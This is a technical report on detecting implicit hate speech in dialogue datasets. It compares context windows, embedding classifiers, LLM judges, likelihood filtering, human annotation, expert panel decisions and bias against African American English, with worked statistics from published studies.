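In a Reddit dataset used by Anuchitanukul and colleagues, annotators marked the posts they could recognise as abusive only from context. These made up 6% of all posts but about a third of the abusive ones. The researchers' best model for this dataset scored an F1 of 68.1% on these posts, against 56.2% for a model that saw only the post itself. Since every post in this subset is abusive, recall rose from about 39% to 52%. On the full dataset, F1 rose only from 51.1% to 52.5%.

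The labels can also hide the benefit of using context, because a detector that correctly recognises a quotation will be marked wrong if the annotators never saw the conversation. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) argues that context is part of what makes something toxic, so isolated text is the wrong thing to measure. This fits a reply like "Yes, exactly", but it seems too strong for a plain slur aimed at a stranger.

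Finally, some models make poor use of the context they get. Anuchitanukul and colleagues found that joining the earlier turns to the target often made results worse, partly because long inputs were cut off. Their better models processed the context separately. One task in the study by Dencker and colleagues was to decide whether a reply agreed with the post it answered. The best model scored 71% without that post and 72% with it, which suggests that it relied mostly on the wording of the reply. Current large language models can probably use a conversation better, but these studies didn't compare their performance with and without context.

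### How many turns to read

The number of earlier turns a detector needs to read varies by corpus. The minimum is the previous turn, which is enough to interpret "Yes, exactly" and most quotations that answer a question. The thread about the Pride parade requires more, because the target appears only at the start. A reasonable default is about four earlier turns, plus the title or opening message if the conversation is longer. This default is a judgement based on examples, not a measured optimum.

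The cost depends on how the software reads the conversation. In the posts that Dencker and colleagues used, adding one earlier post increased the average input from 32 to 84 tokens, or 2.6 times. For a conversation of 20 turns of equal length, the detector has to process:

| Method | Turns processed | Compared with no context |
|---|---|---|
| Each turn alone | 20 | 1 × |
| Each turn with up to four earlier turns | 90 | 4.5 × |
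| Each turn with all earlier turns | 210 | 10.5 × |
| Whole conversation once, labelling every turn | 20 | About 1 ×, plus the instructions and longer answers |

Schouten and colleagues used the last method to label their training data with GPT-4o. It works well for a finished corpus, where the detector can also read later turns, since a shocked reply may show how the other person understood a remark. Very long conversations still have to be split, preferably with some overlap. With any method, the prompt should specify which turn to judge, or the detector may flag a reply because of the insult it answers.

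A dataset maker can save money by using context only where it is likely to matter. Sun and colleagues suggest first checking each reply alone and, if it passes, checking it again with the previous turn. This finds replies that seem harmless alone but agree with a prejudiced turn. However, quotations or counter-speech that fail the first check are never checked in context. For data cleaning, the flagged replies should also go through the second check, which adds little cost because there are usually few of them.

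Xenos and colleagues tried another way to save money, training a model to predict, from a comment alone, whether context would change how people judged it. Its AUC was 0.80, and the 250 comments it ranked highest included clearly more context-dependent ones than a random 250. Such a model could easily learn that short replies like "NO!!" need context. It would probably be worse at flagging a remark like "The three from Lagos?", which looks like a complete, ordinary question.

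Context also adds work for human reviewers, who have to read the extra turns for every item. Xenos and colleagues point out that it is hard to make sure crowd workers have read them. A dataset maker could include a few test items whose answer depends on an earlier turn, such as the shout at the bus stop, and check which workers get them wrong.

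## Classifiers and language models as detectors

To find implicit prejudice, a detector needs more knowledge of language and the world than a keyword filter has, but it also has to be cheap enough to run on millions of turns. Dataset makers have four main methods to choose from:

| Method | Labelled examples needed | Model that processes the whole corpus | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on text embeddings | Many, from people | Small | Score from 0 to 1 |
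| LLM judge with a written policy | Only for testing | Large | Category or grade |
| Classifier trained on a judge's labels | Many, from the judge | Small | Category or grade |
| Likelihood of a hateful phrase | Only for testing | Medium-sized | Log-probability |

### A classifier on text embeddings

A language model can compute an embedding for a whole text as well as for a single word. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings, so a small network can learn which embeddings belong to toxic texts. Only the small network needs training. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, describe how they did this for Apertus, a family of Swiss language models:

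1. They took texts that already had labels for five kinds of harm: bias about race or origin, about gender or sexuality, about religion and about disability, plus violence and abuse. Toxic examples were scarce, so they counted a text as toxic if it scored above zero for any of the five.
2. In each of nine languages, they discarded harmless examples until half of the remaining ones were toxic. They kept 10% aside to choose the best version of the classifier.
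3. They ran every text through XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, to get its embedding.
4. They trained a two-layer network for each language to turn the embedding into a toxicity score.
5. They scored the web documents in each language and dropped the 5% with the highest scores.

A typical network of this kind computes

score = σ(w · f(Wx + b) + c)

Here x is the embedding, and W, b, w and c are numbers that training adjusts. The function f lets the network learn more than a weighted sum, and σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

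That number isn't the probability that a web document is toxic, because half of the training examples were toxic and far fewer web documents are. If the score s is accurate for balanced data and a share π of the real documents is toxic, then

odds of being toxic = s ÷ (1 − s) × π ÷ (1 − π)

If 1% of documents are hateful (π = 0.01), a document that scores 0.9 has odds of being hateful of 9 × 0.01 ÷ 0.99 = 0.09, or a probability of about 8%. A threshold of 0.5 could therefore remove a lot of harmless text.

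Dropping a fixed percentage avoids this problem and limits how much text each language can lose. But it only works well if toxic text is about equally common in every language. Suppose a classifier ranks every toxic document above every harmless one, which no real classifier does:

| Toxic share of a language | Toxic documents removed | Harmless share of removed documents | Toxic share of what remains |
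|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 80% | 0% |
| 5% | All | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | Half | 0% | 5.3% |

Even with a perfect classifier, four out of five deletions are mistakes in the language with the smallest share of toxic documents. In the language with the largest share, half of the toxic documents remain.

The same thing happens with dialogue datasets from different sources. OpenAI's classifier flagged almost nothing in the Dolly dataset, so dropping 5% of its 15,011 conversations would delete about 750 for little benefit. A better method is to have people label texts at several score levels in each language or source, then set each threshold at the score below which too many texts are harmless.

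A single hateful turn may hardly affect the embedding of a whole fifty-turn conversation. Embedding each turn together with a few earlier ones should work better.

### An LLM judge with a written policy

An LLM judge needs no training examples. The developer puts a policy and a text into a prompt and asks the model to choose from a fixed set of answers, which a program records. The policy has to specify which groups it covers, what kinds of attack or insult count, whether the writer must intend them, and how to treat quotations and counter-speech. Researchers disagree on these points. For example, one of the datasets below excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual.

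Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, tested whether a dataset's own definition and label descriptions help models match its human labels. They ran the same models on four English datasets with and without this text. Adding it changed up to 28% of a model's predictions, but agreement with the human labels improved significantly in only 29% of the comparisons and worsened significantly in another 29%.

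A lower score doesn't prove that a model misapplied the definition, because the annotators may not have followed it strictly. Definitions may help more when they supply knowledge the model lacks, as they did with antisemitic myths and coded language.

Paschalides and colleagues also split the definitions into separate questions. For three of the datasets, the models answered whether the text targeted people for a group trait and whether it was abusive, and the text counted as hate only if both answers were yes. This improved the results significantly in 20% of comparisons and made them worse in about 37%. One possible reason is that either answer can now spoil the result. If a model answers each question correctly for 90% of hateful texts, and its mistakes are independent, it gets both right for only

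0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

A plain yes or no leaves the developer with no threshold to adjust. One solution is to ask for a grade. Another is to read the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers and compute

score = p("hate") ÷ (p("hate") + p("not hate")).

The developer also needs a rule for answers that match none of the allowed labels. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to judge texts that language models had written about various groups. In 124 cases, its answer didn't match any allowed label. The researchers labelled those texts by hand and found that 70 were hateful. A program that treats an unusable answer as "not hateful" would have missed all 70.

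### A classifier trained on a judge's labels

Running a large model on a whole corpus is often too expensive, but it can label a sample from which a smaller model learns. Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, did this for LilMoo, a small Hindi language model:

1. They drew a random sample of 320,000 documents, equal to about 0.4% of their final corpus.
2. They had Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, grade each document's toxicity from 1 to 5.
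3. They trained a classifier to predict the grades from embeddings, which came from a much smaller model called Hindi-RoBERTa.
4. They graded the whole corpus with this classifier and moved documents with a grade of 4 or 5 into a separate subset, which other researchers can use to study toxicity.

The threshold's effect depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Grade 2 includes "subtle negative sentiment" and grade 4 includes "harmful stereotypes", so a remark that women are wonderful colleagues, just too gentle for police work, could get either grade. If it got a 2, it would stay in the training data.

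The classifier predicted the exact grade for 70% of test documents. When Fatimah and colleagues reduced the grades to two, toxic and acceptable, its accuracy was 89.6% and its average F1 over the two classes was 74%. These two figures imply an F1 of about 94% for acceptable documents but only about 54% for toxic ones.

The test results imply that the classifier correctly flagged about 6% of the test documents as toxic, but it flagged only 0.6% of the final corpus, or 498,892 documents. Either the test documents were much more toxic than the corpus, or the classifier behaved differently on the corpus. The test therefore gives little idea of how many of the flagged documents in the corpus are toxic.

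All these figures measure agreement with Qwen, so if Qwen consistently misses a kind of prejudice, they count the classifier as correct when it misses it too. The smaller model is also usually less accurate than the model that labeled its training data. In ToxiREX, for example, the XLM-RoBERTa model trained on GPT-4o's labels scored ten points below GPT-4o.

Document length matters here, as it did with the C4 blocklist. The flagged Hindi documents average about 3,100 tokens, compared with 1,100 for the rest. The reason is unclear, since the classifier trained on at most 512 tokens of each document. If it also processed only the first 512 when filtering, it would have missed any hateful content after that point.

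A random sample may contain too few hateful turns for a dataset maker who wants to study hate. OpenAI's classifier flagged 0.14% of WildChat as hateful. At that rate, 320,000 turns would contain only about 450 hateful ones. Adding turns that an older detector has flagged would provide more examples, but mostly of hate that detector could already find.

### Scoring a text by a hateful continuation

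A racist sentence is more likely to follow a racist rant than a recipe. Its probability is therefore a clue to what came before it, and any language model can compute that probability. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, turned this idea into a filter:

1. They trained a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters on 366 GB of unfiltered web text.
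2. They wrote "trigger phrases" typical of the rhetoric they wanted to remove, such as "Social justice warriors hate the white race."
3. They took the beginning of each document and added one of the phrases, keeping the total to at most 384 tokens.
4. They computed how likely the phrase was after that text, and repeated this with the other phrases.
5. They removed the document if its highest score was above a threshold.

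In symbols, with d for the excerpt and t for a trigger phrase,

score(d) = max over t of log p(t | d)

The threshold was a log-probability of −4.0, presumably averaged per token, since few documents would make a whole phrase that likely. If so, it corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, per token. Filtering at this threshold shrank the corpus by 3.7%.

Eleven people from the researchers' company, Cohere, read a sample of documents and classified them:

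| Type of document | Proposed for removal | Proposed to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.43% | 0.66% |
| Discusses or opposes harmful views | 5.86% | 0.80% |
| Harmless | 83.16% | 92.66% |
| Unreadable or not in English | 1.55% | 5.88% |

The documents proposed for removal were 14 times as likely to be harmful as the others, but more than four in five were harmless. They appear to be the 10% with the highest scores. If so, the method would find

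(0.10 × 9.43) ÷ (0.10 × 9.43 + 0.90 × 0.66) = 61%

of the harmful documents. A stricter threshold would find fewer, though probably with better precision.

The method also flags counter-speech, probably because a page that criticises racists may well quote them. In a conversation, the trigger phrase works like the next turn, and a racist reply is quite likely during an argument with a racist, even if the last speaker was the one objecting.

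Ngo and colleagues found that smaller models, with 128 and 355 million parameters, didn't reliably find the right documents. Trigger phrases about politics worked better than phrases about sexism or homophobia, perhaps because the corpus contained a lot of news. The method has the advantage of needing no labelled training examples, and it can target a new kind of rhetoric with just a new phrase. It also removed mostly documents that Perspective API didn't rate as toxic. Because its precision is low, it seems better suited to choosing documents for review than to deleting them.

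### How detectors do on chatbot prompts

Many classifiers were trained on social media posts, where people mostly state their views, but chatbot users mostly ask questions and give instructions. For example, one user politely asked for a ranking of races by IQ.

That prompt comes from a test by Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, who collected 10,166 English prompts from an online demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot. They used only the first message of each conversation. Four researchers did the labelling and judged 7.18% of the prompts toxic. The team then tested existing detectors on half of the prompts, as well as versions of a model called RoBERTa that they had trained on different datasets:

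| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 84.3% | 11.7% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxiGen | 20.4% | 61.3% |
| RoBERTa trained on ConvAbuse | 59.5% | 46.7% |
| RoBERTa trained on the other half of ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% |

Perspective and OpenAI's classifier were usually right about the prompts they flagged, but they missed roughly 90% or more of toxic prompts. HateBERT's precision was below 7.18%, the share of prompts that were toxic, so flagging prompts at random would have been slightly more precise. Training on other chatbot prompts improved detection greatly. Some of the gain probably came from using the same website and annotators for the training and test data, so it would probably be somewhat smaller on another chat log.

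Perspective's recall is poor at its normal threshold but improves when the threshold is lowered. To save work, Lin and colleagues treated most prompts with a Perspective score below about 0.04 as harmless without reading them. In a trial, this threshold missed only one of 48 toxic prompts, and in the first stage of the project it left 39% of the prompts for people to read. A detector can therefore save reviewers more than half of their work even if it would be nearly useless for automatic removal at its normal threshold.

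### Estimating what two detectors miss

Running two detectors finds more toxic turns than running one, and their overlap can help estimate how many both miss. Zhao and colleagues ran Detoxify and OpenAI's classifier on WildChat. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user turns, OpenAI's classifier flagged 6.05%, and 3.73% were flagged by both. They didn't estimate how many toxic turns both detectors missed. The rough calculation below uses their figures but isn't one of their findings.

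Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Here the two detectors are the two catches. Suppose every flag is right and the detectors make their mistakes independently. Detoxify should then find the same share of the turns that OpenAI's classifier flagged as of all toxic turns. If T is the true toxic share,

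3.73 ÷ 6.05 = 8.12 ÷ T

T = 8.12 × 6.05 ÷ 3.73 ≈ 13.2%

At least one detector flagged 10.46% of user turns, which leaves about 2.7% that are toxic but unflagged. On these assumptions, the two detectors together have a recall of 79%.

The independence assumption is doubtful because both detectors detect plain abuse more easily than polite prejudice, so they tend to miss the same turns. Toxic turns that neither can detect don't appear in any of the three figures, so the calculation leaves them out and the true rate would be higher than 13.2%.

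The detectors also cover different categories, which has the opposite effect. Detoxify has a category for obscenity, while OpenAI's classifier has none for swearing. If Detoxify flagged many turns only for swearing, the small overlap reflects different definitions of toxicity, and 13.2% is too high.

Some flags are also wrong. Zhao and colleagues checked turns that only one detector had flagged and found that most were really toxic, but "most" leaves room for many errors, especially since they used a low threshold of 0.1 for Detoxify. If a fifth of these single flags were wrong and all the double flags were right, the estimate would fall to

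7.24 × 5.59 ÷ 3.73 = 10.8%.

A classifier's recall on one dataset can't reliably be used to estimate how much toxic content another dataset contains. OpenAI's classifier flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat. If its precision and recall there were the same as on ToxicChat, 44% of user turns would be toxic, which is hard to believe. Its recall is probably higher on WildChat because most of the toxic content there is sexual, which is likely easier to recognise.

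The estimate is easy to test. If it is right, about 3% of unflagged turns are toxic, so a person reading a random sample of 1,000 should find around 30. A very different number would mean at least one of the assumptions is badly wrong. A separate estimate for hate would need the overlap between the detectors in that category, which Zhao and colleagues don't give.

### How detectors do on text written by models

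In a chatbot log, a model wrote half of the turns. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HateBench*, tested eight detectors on 7,838 texts about 34 groups, written by six language models. They got some of the texts with ordinary prompts and others with jailbreaks. Three of the researchers labelled them using the United Nations' definition of hate speech. The last two columns show how four of the detectors did on GPT-4's texts alone and on comments by people:

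| Detector | F1, all six models | F1, GPT-4 only | F1, human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 86.4% | 82.4% | 74.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 85.2% | 65.8% | 63.2% |
| Perspective API | 82.1% | 62.1% | 67.9% |
| Detoxify (original version) | 78.2% | 59.8% | 59.5% |

The detectors generally did better on the models' texts than on people's comments, perhaps because people write in more varied ways. But most of them did much worse on GPT-4's texts than on GPT-3.5's, partly because GPT-4 often used profanity for emphasis. Profanity appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective correctly classified 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but only 46.3% of GPT-4's.

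Shen and colleagues also replaced each word in a text with a placeholder and measured how much the detector's score changed. For TweetHate, Perspective and OpenAI's classifier alike, "gay" was the most influential word. On the models' texts, Perspective's F1 ranged from 66.7% for those about gay people to 93.3% for those about Christians. (The next section discusses how biased labels contribute to such differences.)

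Becker and colleagues repeated the study in 2026 and tested GPT-5-mini as a judge on the original texts. Its accuracy was 86.6%, the same as TweetHate's, but its recall was higher (91.8% against 80.8%) and its precision was lower (81.7% against 89.2%). It classified 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. Its F1 was 95.9% for texts about Christians but only 76.1% for texts about Black people and 75.4% for texts about Asian people, so using a newer language model had not removed the differences between groups.

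Recent models may also produce less hate. Becker and colleagues sent the old prompts and jailbreaks to newer models, and their judge labeled no texts from GPT-5-nano or GPT-OSS as hateful. It labeled 1,253 texts from a small Mistral model as hateful, more than from any other model in the study. The amount of hateful text a detector has to find in a log therefore depends partly on which models produced the log.

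### Accuracy and cost of current models

Paschalides and colleagues compared two commercial language models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, with cheaper alternatives. CoPE is a dedicated safety model that applies whatever policy it receives. Jev and Decider are "decision models", which choose one of several specified answers to a question. The table gives each model's F1, averaged over hateful and harmless texts, when it had the dataset's definition and answered in one step:

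| Model | Texts written to fool classifiers | YouTube, Reddit and Twitter comments | Twitter and Gab posts | Constructed test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 89.7% | 68.2% | 77.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.8% | 69.1% | 67.7% | 97.4% |
| Jev | 82.6% | 69.1% | 73.8% | 96.0% |
| CoPE | 82.6% | 67.6% | 64.1% | 93.6% |
| Decider | 58.6% | 80.1% | 67.7% | 73.0% |

The constructed sentences in the last column test specific abilities, such as recognising threats or counter-speech, and the best models get nearly all of them right. Real comments are much harder. GPT-6 Sol scored 68.2% on them, close to Perspective's score in HateBench on comments from the same collection, although the two tests aren't directly comparable.

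Decider, a small model, did best on the ordinary comments but badly on two of the other datasets. This may be because it flags less. Only 24% of the comments were hateful, compared with 69% of the constructed sentences, so a model that flags less has an advantage on the comments. GPT-5-mini, by contrast, flagged too many of the HateBench texts. Hate often makes up well under 1% of turns in dialogue data, so a developer should test detectors on data with a realistic share of hate before deciding that the largest model is best.

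Older classifiers trained on labelled examples did well only on material similar to their training data. When Paschalides and colleagues tested such classifiers on a different dataset, the classifiers' F1 scores fell by up to 54 points.

A cheaper model's price is often a better reason to choose it than its accuracy. On the constructed sentences, Jev scored within 1.6 points of GPT-6 Sol and cost about 97% less. Small general models are also cheap. Becker and colleagues budgeted $15 for their judge, which labelled more than 16,000 texts, or less than a tenth of a cent per text. At that rate, judging every user turn in WildChat would cost about $2,400. The actual cost would be higher because those turns are longer, and including earlier turns for context would multiply it several times over.

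A developer with a large corpus can first run an embedding classifier with a low threshold, then send only the flagged turns to a language model judge. If the classifier flags 5% of turns, the judge costs a twentieth as much as it would on the whole corpus, but it can't catch anything the classifier missed.

### Languages with less data

The previous section's tests of current models used only English. Other languages often have fewer labelled examples and ready-made detectors. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained Apertus on text in 1,811 languages but built toxicity classifiers for only nine. They don't include Russian, which accounts for about 12% of turns in WildChat.

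An LLM judge can cover more languages because it doesn't need labelled training examples in each, but it doesn't necessarily work equally well in all of them. Becker and colleagues cite research in which multilingual language models often did worse on real data than smaller models trained for the task. They also cite SEA-HateCheck, a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages, in which slang and implicit hate caused persistent failures.

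Dedicated safety models may not have the categories a project needs. *RedVox* (2026), a study of speech models in several languages, assessed whether each reply was related to the request as well as whether it was safe and fair. Existing multilingual moderation models such as Qwen3Guard couldn't judge whether a reply was related to the request, so the study used GPT-5.5. The model received both the request and the reply, along with examples in the same language, and its labels were checked against 250 entries labelled by people.

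This kind of check takes little work and is worth doing in every language, but small samples give only rough estimates. If a judge is right about 90% of 50 texts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. It is much larger for recall, because 50 random turns will probably contain no hate. The test set for each language therefore needs some hateful turns chosen by native speakers, including ones with local slang and stereotypes.

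## Human reviewers, their disagreements and bias against dialects

People write most of the labels that classifiers learn from and that developers use to test LLM judges, and people often decide what happens to the turns a detector flags. If the reviewers share a blind spot, the detector will probably have it too.

### How a review is run

A careful review usually has five steps:

1. The dataset maker writes guidelines that define each category, list the groups covered and explain how to treat quotations, counter-speech and jokes between friends.
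2. Reviewers label a practice set, compare their answers with agreed ones and discuss the differences.
3. Several reviewers label each turn without seeing one another's answers.
4. The team measures how often they agree. If agreement is low, it rewrites the guidelines or repeats the training.
5. A rule fixed in advance settles the remaining disputes, for example a majority vote or a senior reviewer's decision.

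Training matters because people don't always follow written instructions. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) examined pairs of tweets from an earlier project. Each pair had a tweet in African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans speak, and a crowd worker's translation of it into standard American English. Workers were instructed to keep every swear word except one racial slur, but in over 10% of pairs, the original still had more swear words than the translation.

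The share of turns on which reviewers agree is a poor measure when hate is rare. If two reviewers each marked a random 1% of turns as hateful without reading any, they would agree on 98% of them. Kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of turns on which the reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two reviewers read 100 turns and each calls 20 hateful, but only 12 turns are called hateful by both. They agree on those 12 and on the 72 that neither called hateful, so pₒ is 0.84. pₑ is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

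Agreement depends heavily on the question. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American English, all with a background in linguistics, about texts from C4:

| Question | κ |
|---|---|
| Does the text contain features of the dialect? | 0.75 |
| Did a native speaker probably write it? | 0.62 |
| Did a human write it? | 0.58 |
| Is it appropriate for a language model to generate? | 0.19 |
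| Does it reinforce a stereotype? | −0.02 |

The annotators agreed fairly well on questions of fact, but they agreed no more than chance would predict on whether a text was stereotyped, even though they shared a dialect and an academic field. Deas and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in personal perspective, which more training may not remove.

One response is to split the judgement into parts. Gong and Cho (2023), in *A Study of Annotation Methods for Analysing Inappropriateness in AI Training Corpora*, designed a Korean scheme for corpora used to train conversational AI. Their reviewers look for four kinds of inappropriate content: immorality, aggression, disparagement and bias. They then record four more things about each expression:

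| Factor | What reviewers record |
|---|---|
| Explicitness | Explicit or implicit |
| Context | Positive or negative |
| Domain | The area the expression concerns |
| Intensity | Strong or weak |

Gong and Cho added a bias category because earlier schemes had left it out. Without it, a reviewer would have no suitable label for the remark that women are wonderful colleagues but too gentle for police work, because the remark isn't aggressive and may not be meant to disparage anyone.

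Companies want intensity ratings, but reviewers tend to disagree about them. Under the scheme, reviewers therefore consider explicitness and context when they rate intensity. This should at least help a team find out why two reviewers disagree. For example, one may have missed an implication, while the other thought the speakers were joking. A demonstration on examples from a corpus shows that people can apply the scheme, but not that it improves agreement.

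### The decisions of a Korean expert panel

Some cases remain hard even for experts with a precise definition and plenty of time. KISO, the Korea Internet Self-Governance Organization, has a panel of specialists in fields such as law, linguistics, sociology and media. Its member companies send it posts and comments they are unsure about. To count as hate speech, an expression must meet three conditions:

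1. It concerns a trait such as race, region, age, sex, religion or illness.
2. It targets a group with that trait, or the group's members.
3. It justifies, encourages or reinforces discrimination, or incites violence.

The panel must also consider context, including the post's purpose and where it appeared. If it finds hate speech, the companies must act, for example by deleting the post or adding a warning. If a post only demeans or mocks a group, the panel can refer it back to the company, which decides what to do.

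The panel issued its first decisions in March 2024 and another set in December 2025:

| Decision | March 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 7 | 4 |
| Demeaning, referred to the company | 9 | 4 |
| Neither | 44 | 7 |
| Dismissed on procedural grounds | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 64 | 15 |

The higher share of hate speech in 2025 doesn't mean that Korean comments got worse, because the companies chose the cases and the mix of topics changed.

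Most of the 2024 cases failed the third condition. KISO's *Summary of the Hate Speech Committee's Decisions of March 15, 2024* (2024) includes several comments that use a Korean pun to compare Protestantism to a dog. Under a report of a pastor's arrest for sex crimes, one commenter told readers to flee such churches. The panel found the comment coarse but not hateful, though some members thought that "flee" was incitement. Another commenter mocked a pastor's political speech and called for a law against the religion. The panel referred that comment to the company, though some members again wanted to call it hate speech. The panel reasoned that a religion with many followers should tolerate harsher criticism than a minority.

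Four cases in KISO's *Summary of the Hate Speech Committee's Decisions of December 1, 2025* (2025) show how much can depend on the wording. Two of them concern Joseonjok, ethnic Koreans from China.

| Comment, paraphrased | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone got a mocking imitation of Chinese thrown at them | Neither | The verb shows that the writer was on the receiving end |
| Please deport all Chinese people, they scare me | Neither | The writer was expressing a personal wish |
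| Joseonjok are a cancer, and we must stop them taking root here | Hate speech, by all seven members | It dehumanises a group and calls for its exclusion |
| Nearly all Joseonjok are murderers and swindlers, and they are trash | Demeaning, referred | It is contemptuous but doesn't call for discrimination; some members disagreed |

The first decision is convincing, although the original post had disappeared and the panel had to rely on one verb form. The second is harder to defend because KISO's own guideline covers demands to exclude a group, and the panel admitted that the word "deport" might qualify. A classifier trained on these decisions could learn to treat a call for mass deportation as harmless if it begins with "please".

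The panel had reason to set a high threshold, since its decisions limit what people can say in public. A dataset maker can set a lower one, because leaving a comment out of a training corpus doesn't stop anyone from saying it. By this report's definitions, the remark about murderers and swindlers is hateful, and the demand for deportation is hateful or at least discriminatory. The panel's middle category and its habit of recording dissent are worth copying. Its procedure is much too slow for a whole corpus, but a small expert group could use it to decide a few dozen hard cases and add them to the guidelines as examples.

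### How much there is to read

Suppose a corpus has a million turns, 1% of them hateful, and a detector has 90% recall and wrongly flags 5% of harmless turns. The reviewers will receive

- 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000 hateful turns
- 990,000 × 0.05 = 49,500 harmless turns

for a total of 58,500. Only 15% of what they read is hateful, and the detector has missed another 1,000 hateful turns that they never see.

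*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for TIME, reports that three workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. At that speed, having three people label each of the 58,500 turns would take 702 to 1,170 shifts, or about three to five years of one person's work. The workers' employer, Sama, said they labelled 70 passages per shift, and at that rate the review would take about eleven years. The passages ranged from around 100 words to more than 1,000, so many chat turns would be quicker to read, but reviewers also have to read the earlier turns for context.

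The detector's false positive rate matters more for this workload than its recall. The second row below shows the effect of lowering it, and the third uses the share of WildChat that OpenAI's classifier labelled as hate:

| Share of turns that are hateful | Harmless turns wrongly flagged | Turns to review | Hateful turns among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 58,500 | 9,000 (15%) |
| 1% | 1% | 18,900 | 9,000 (48%) |
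| 0.14% | 5% | 51,190 | 1,260 (2.5%) |

In the last case, reviewers would read about 40 turns for each hateful one. Reviewers who almost always answer "harmless" may start to do so without reading properly. Mixing a few known hateful turns into the queue would show whether this is happening.

Checking what the detector missed is also a lot of work. In the original example, the 1,000 missed turns are spread among 941,500 unflagged ones, or about one in 940. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged turns would probably contain one or none. The team would have to read about 10,000 to find ten, and even that would give only a rough estimate. It would find more by reading mostly turns that scored just below the detector's threshold, but it would then have to correct for this uneven sampling when estimating the total.

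### Dialect bias, from label to filter

African American English has rules that outsiders often mistake for errors. For example, "He be driving" means that he drives regularly. The bias against the dialect arises because some of its words and spellings are more common in texts that annotators call offensive.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes two studies by Sap and colleagues that traced bias against dialects to the labelling. The first, from 2019, found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The tweets hadn't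 changed, so part of the problem lay in how people read them. Some annotators may also have become more cautious once they knew the writer was probably Black.

The second study, from 2022, found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would remove more of what Black people write and keep more of the abuse aimed at them.

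More recent models show the same pattern. In Ghimire's *How AI Fails* (2025), the widely used model toxic-bert scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average, and gave it identity hate scores 8.8 times as high. The second figure may exaggerate the difference, because a ratio can be large when both scores are tiny. Such comparisons also need texts that differ only in dialect. In the tweet pairs that Harvey and colleagues examined, a model could score the original higher just because the translator had removed a swear word when translating it.

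These biases matter for training data because developers use such models as filters. Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters for language, quality or toxicity on web texts that another classifier had associated with either African American or white American English. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American texts. Their counts suggest that C4's word list also had a large effect. The list removed 37% of the texts in African American English (reducing them from 447,032 to 280,604), but only 8% of C4's pages overall.

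This evidence relies on a classifier that often misidentified the dialect. When the three native speakers read C4 texts that it had rated more than 90% likely to be African American English, they found features of the dialect in only 23% of them. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. If the web texts in the filter test were similar, some of the filters were right to remove them. The test therefore shows a bias against texts that the classifier labeled as African American English, but the bias against the dialect itself is probably smaller.

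Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of real conversations in African American English than song lyrics or tweets. This is encouraging for dialogue data, but the web has few such transcripts.

Keeping everything isn't a solution either. The annotators thought that non-native speakers or machines had probably written 51% of the C4 texts with features of the dialect. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. The annotators also judged that 24.5% of the texts that C4's word list didn't filter out reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed so little about this that three other annotators could have given a very different figure.

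Commercial moderation services also misclassify text about some groups. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw with five million queries. All five missed implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. They also wrongly flagged counter-speech, reclaimed slurs (slurs that group members use among themselves without hostility) and harmless text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest. A dataset maker can't fix both problems by moving the flagging threshold, because reducing one kind of error increases the other.

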